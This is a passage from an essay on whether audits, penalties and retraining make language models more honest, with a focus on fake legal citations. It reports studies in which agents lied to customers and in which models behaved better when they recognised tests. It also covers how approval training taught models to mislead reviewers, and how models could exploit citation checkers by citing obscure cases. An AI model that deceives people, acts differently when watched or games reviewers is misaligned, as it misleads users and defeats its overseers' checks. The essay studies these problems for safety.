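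Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to vary monitoring, audits or penalties and then measure false statements, but two come fairly close. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), AI agents dealt with customers who trusted them to different degrees. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, customers with low initial trust detected 72% of the lies that agents told without instructions to deceive, while customers with high initial trust detected 32%. The agents still lied to both groups at almost the same rate, in about 38% of the relevant exchanges for these 11 models and 24% to 25% across all 18.

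The other experiment, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), used a game in which agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone. When the rules did not permit lying, 44% of announcements were still dishonest, and permitting it raised the figure to 65%. Giving agents a memory of their neighbours' behaviour made little difference to the overall rate, although one would expect people to be more honest with someone who remembers their last lie. The 44% may overstate the dishonesty because the researchers compared each announcement with the agent's next move, so they could not distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

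Both results suggest that models don't automatically become more honest when a lie is easier to catch or remember. They are weak evidence about penalties, because the comparisons varied customers' trust, permission to lie and memory, but not the penalty for lying. A better experiment would tell agents that an auditor checks 1%, 10% or 50% of their statements, impose a stated penalty for each falsehood found, and include questions that the auditor can't check.

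Even that experiment would be hard to interpret if the models recognised it as a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). Over one OpenAI training run, the share of test episodes in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also found evidence that models misbehave less when they believe they are being tested.

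In a hypothetical example, a model lies in 30% of situations it takes to be real and 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of the tests, researchers will measure a lying rate of 29.5%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 24.9%, although its behaviour in real use is the same. The problem is probably worse when researchers vary a threat, because a prompt that announces strict audits may look like a test. A drop in lying under strict audits could mean that the model responds to penalties, or only that it recognised the test. The 20.6% figure is also probably a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

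### The user, the company and the model

In court filings, the penalty almost always falls on the user. This is reasonable when a lawyer signs a brief, because the lawyer has promised to check it and can do so. Judges penalize lawyers even when they used a specialist product. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, the lawyer had relied on Lexis+ AI, from the legal publisher LexisNexis, and the court held that good-faith use of a reputable tool is no excuse. Rodriguez notes that LexisNexis advises users to check any citation that lacks a link. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier tests that found false information in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations.

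Punishing users one at a time is slow, and a lawyer who becomes more careful protects only their own clients. A company that fixes its model reduces errors for everyone who uses it. The difference between 1.23% and 6.57% in Liu's tests came from changes to ChatGPT, and no individual sanction could have had an effect that large. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers can deter companies, but a sanction on a lawyer costs the chatbot's provider nothing directly. Any pressure companies feel over fake citations probably comes more from customers than from judges.

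A model has no money or licence to lose. A warning in its instructions may change what it writes in that conversation, as it apparently did for GPT-4's trades, but a punishment in one conversation does not carry over to the next. Retraining is the lasting equivalent of a penalty because it changes the weights so that later instances are less likely to produce the same kind of statement. It works whether or not the model has anything like a fear of being caught, but it requires the provider to know which answers were false.

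### Training on logged falsehoods

Conversation logs can supply those answers. Suppose a lawyer complains that a chatbot invented a case about airline liability. The provider could use the complaint as follows:

1. It retrieves the conversation, with the system prompt, the model version and any documents the model had read.
2. A reviewer confirms that the case does not exist and looks for the cause. If the false citation came from a web page, or the deployer's instructions demanded one, retraining the model may be the wrong remedy.
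3. Someone writes a better answer to the same question, either citing a real case or stating that the chatbot could not find one.
4. The provider trains the model to prefer the better answer to the false one.
5. It tests the new version on similar questions that it kept out of the training, to see whether the model has learned more than the correction of a single answer.

Charlotin's database would not be enough for this. It records what people filed and what the judge decided, but usually not what they asked the AI, and many entries don't identify the tool. If the missing details exist, they are in the provider's log.

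A provider hardly needs complaints to find fake citations, because it can generate thousands of citations and look them up automatically, much as Liu and colleagues did. Logs are more valuable for errors that nobody thought to test, such as an airline chatbot's wrong rule about bereavement fares. They also record users' actual questions, which may differ greatly from a laboratory's test questions. A provider should replace real names in accusations before training on them, so that the model does not learn the accusation along with the correction.

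Used this way, records kept for accountability after the event also help a provider make the next version more honest. Strictly, this training targets truthfulness, but the third step brings it closer to honesty if the better answer admits uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that common tests discourage admitting uncertainty. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

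They propose that a wrong answer should lose points. If it costs three points, a model with a chance c of being right can expect

c − 3 × (1 − c)

points from answering. This is above zero only if c is more than 75%, so a model that wants the most points will admit ignorance whenever it is less sure than that.

### Falsehoods that reviewers miss

Training can penalize only the false statements that someone detects. If reviewers mistake a false answer for a true one, they reward it, and the model may learn to produce falsehoods that reviewers miss.

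The scoring rule shows how serious this could be. Suppose reviewers catch a share d of false answers and give the rest a full point. The expected score for answering is then

c + (1 − c) × (1 − 4d).

| Share of false answers that reviewers catch | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0% |

When reviewers catch only a quarter of false answers, even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. A larger penalty can compensate, as it can with people. If reviewers catch one false answer in 20, the penalty has to be at least 19 points to remove the advantage of pure invention. But on subjects where reviewers catch every false answer, the same penalty would stop the model from answering unless it was more than 95% sure, which users would find very annoying.

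Experimental evidence supports the objection. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval in the usual way, with no instruction to deceive anyone, and gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. After the training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks, but the models had not become better at the tasks.

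Automatic checks also leave some citations unresolved. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) looked up model-generated citations in public databases and could not determine whether 9.37% of the legal ones were real, compared with 0.10% of the academic ones. Its main analysis did not count these as fabricated. That is sensible for a researcher who wants to avoid false accusations, but it would be risky as a training signal. A model rewarded for every citation the checker failed to reject would do well by citing obscure cases missing from the database.

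A provider can reduce the danger by rewarding only answers that someone has confirmed and leaving unchecked ones out of training. It can also have experts spend much longer checking a small random sample, and keep some of those results out of training as a separate test. If ordinary reviewers report fewer falsehoods after retraining but the experts find as many as before, the model has probably become better at getting past the reviewers.

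Old logs also help, because some falsehoods come to light only months later, when a customer is refused a refund or a judge can't find a case. A provider that still has the conversation can see whether reviewers approved the answer, correct the label and search for similar mistakes. If it has deleted the conversation, the reward for that falsehood stays in the model's training. Training can reward falsehoods even without a logging programme, because companies already train chatbots on human approval. The problem remains worst for claims that reviewers can't practically check, such as an accusation against a private person. Providers should probably train models to decline to make such claims rather than guess.
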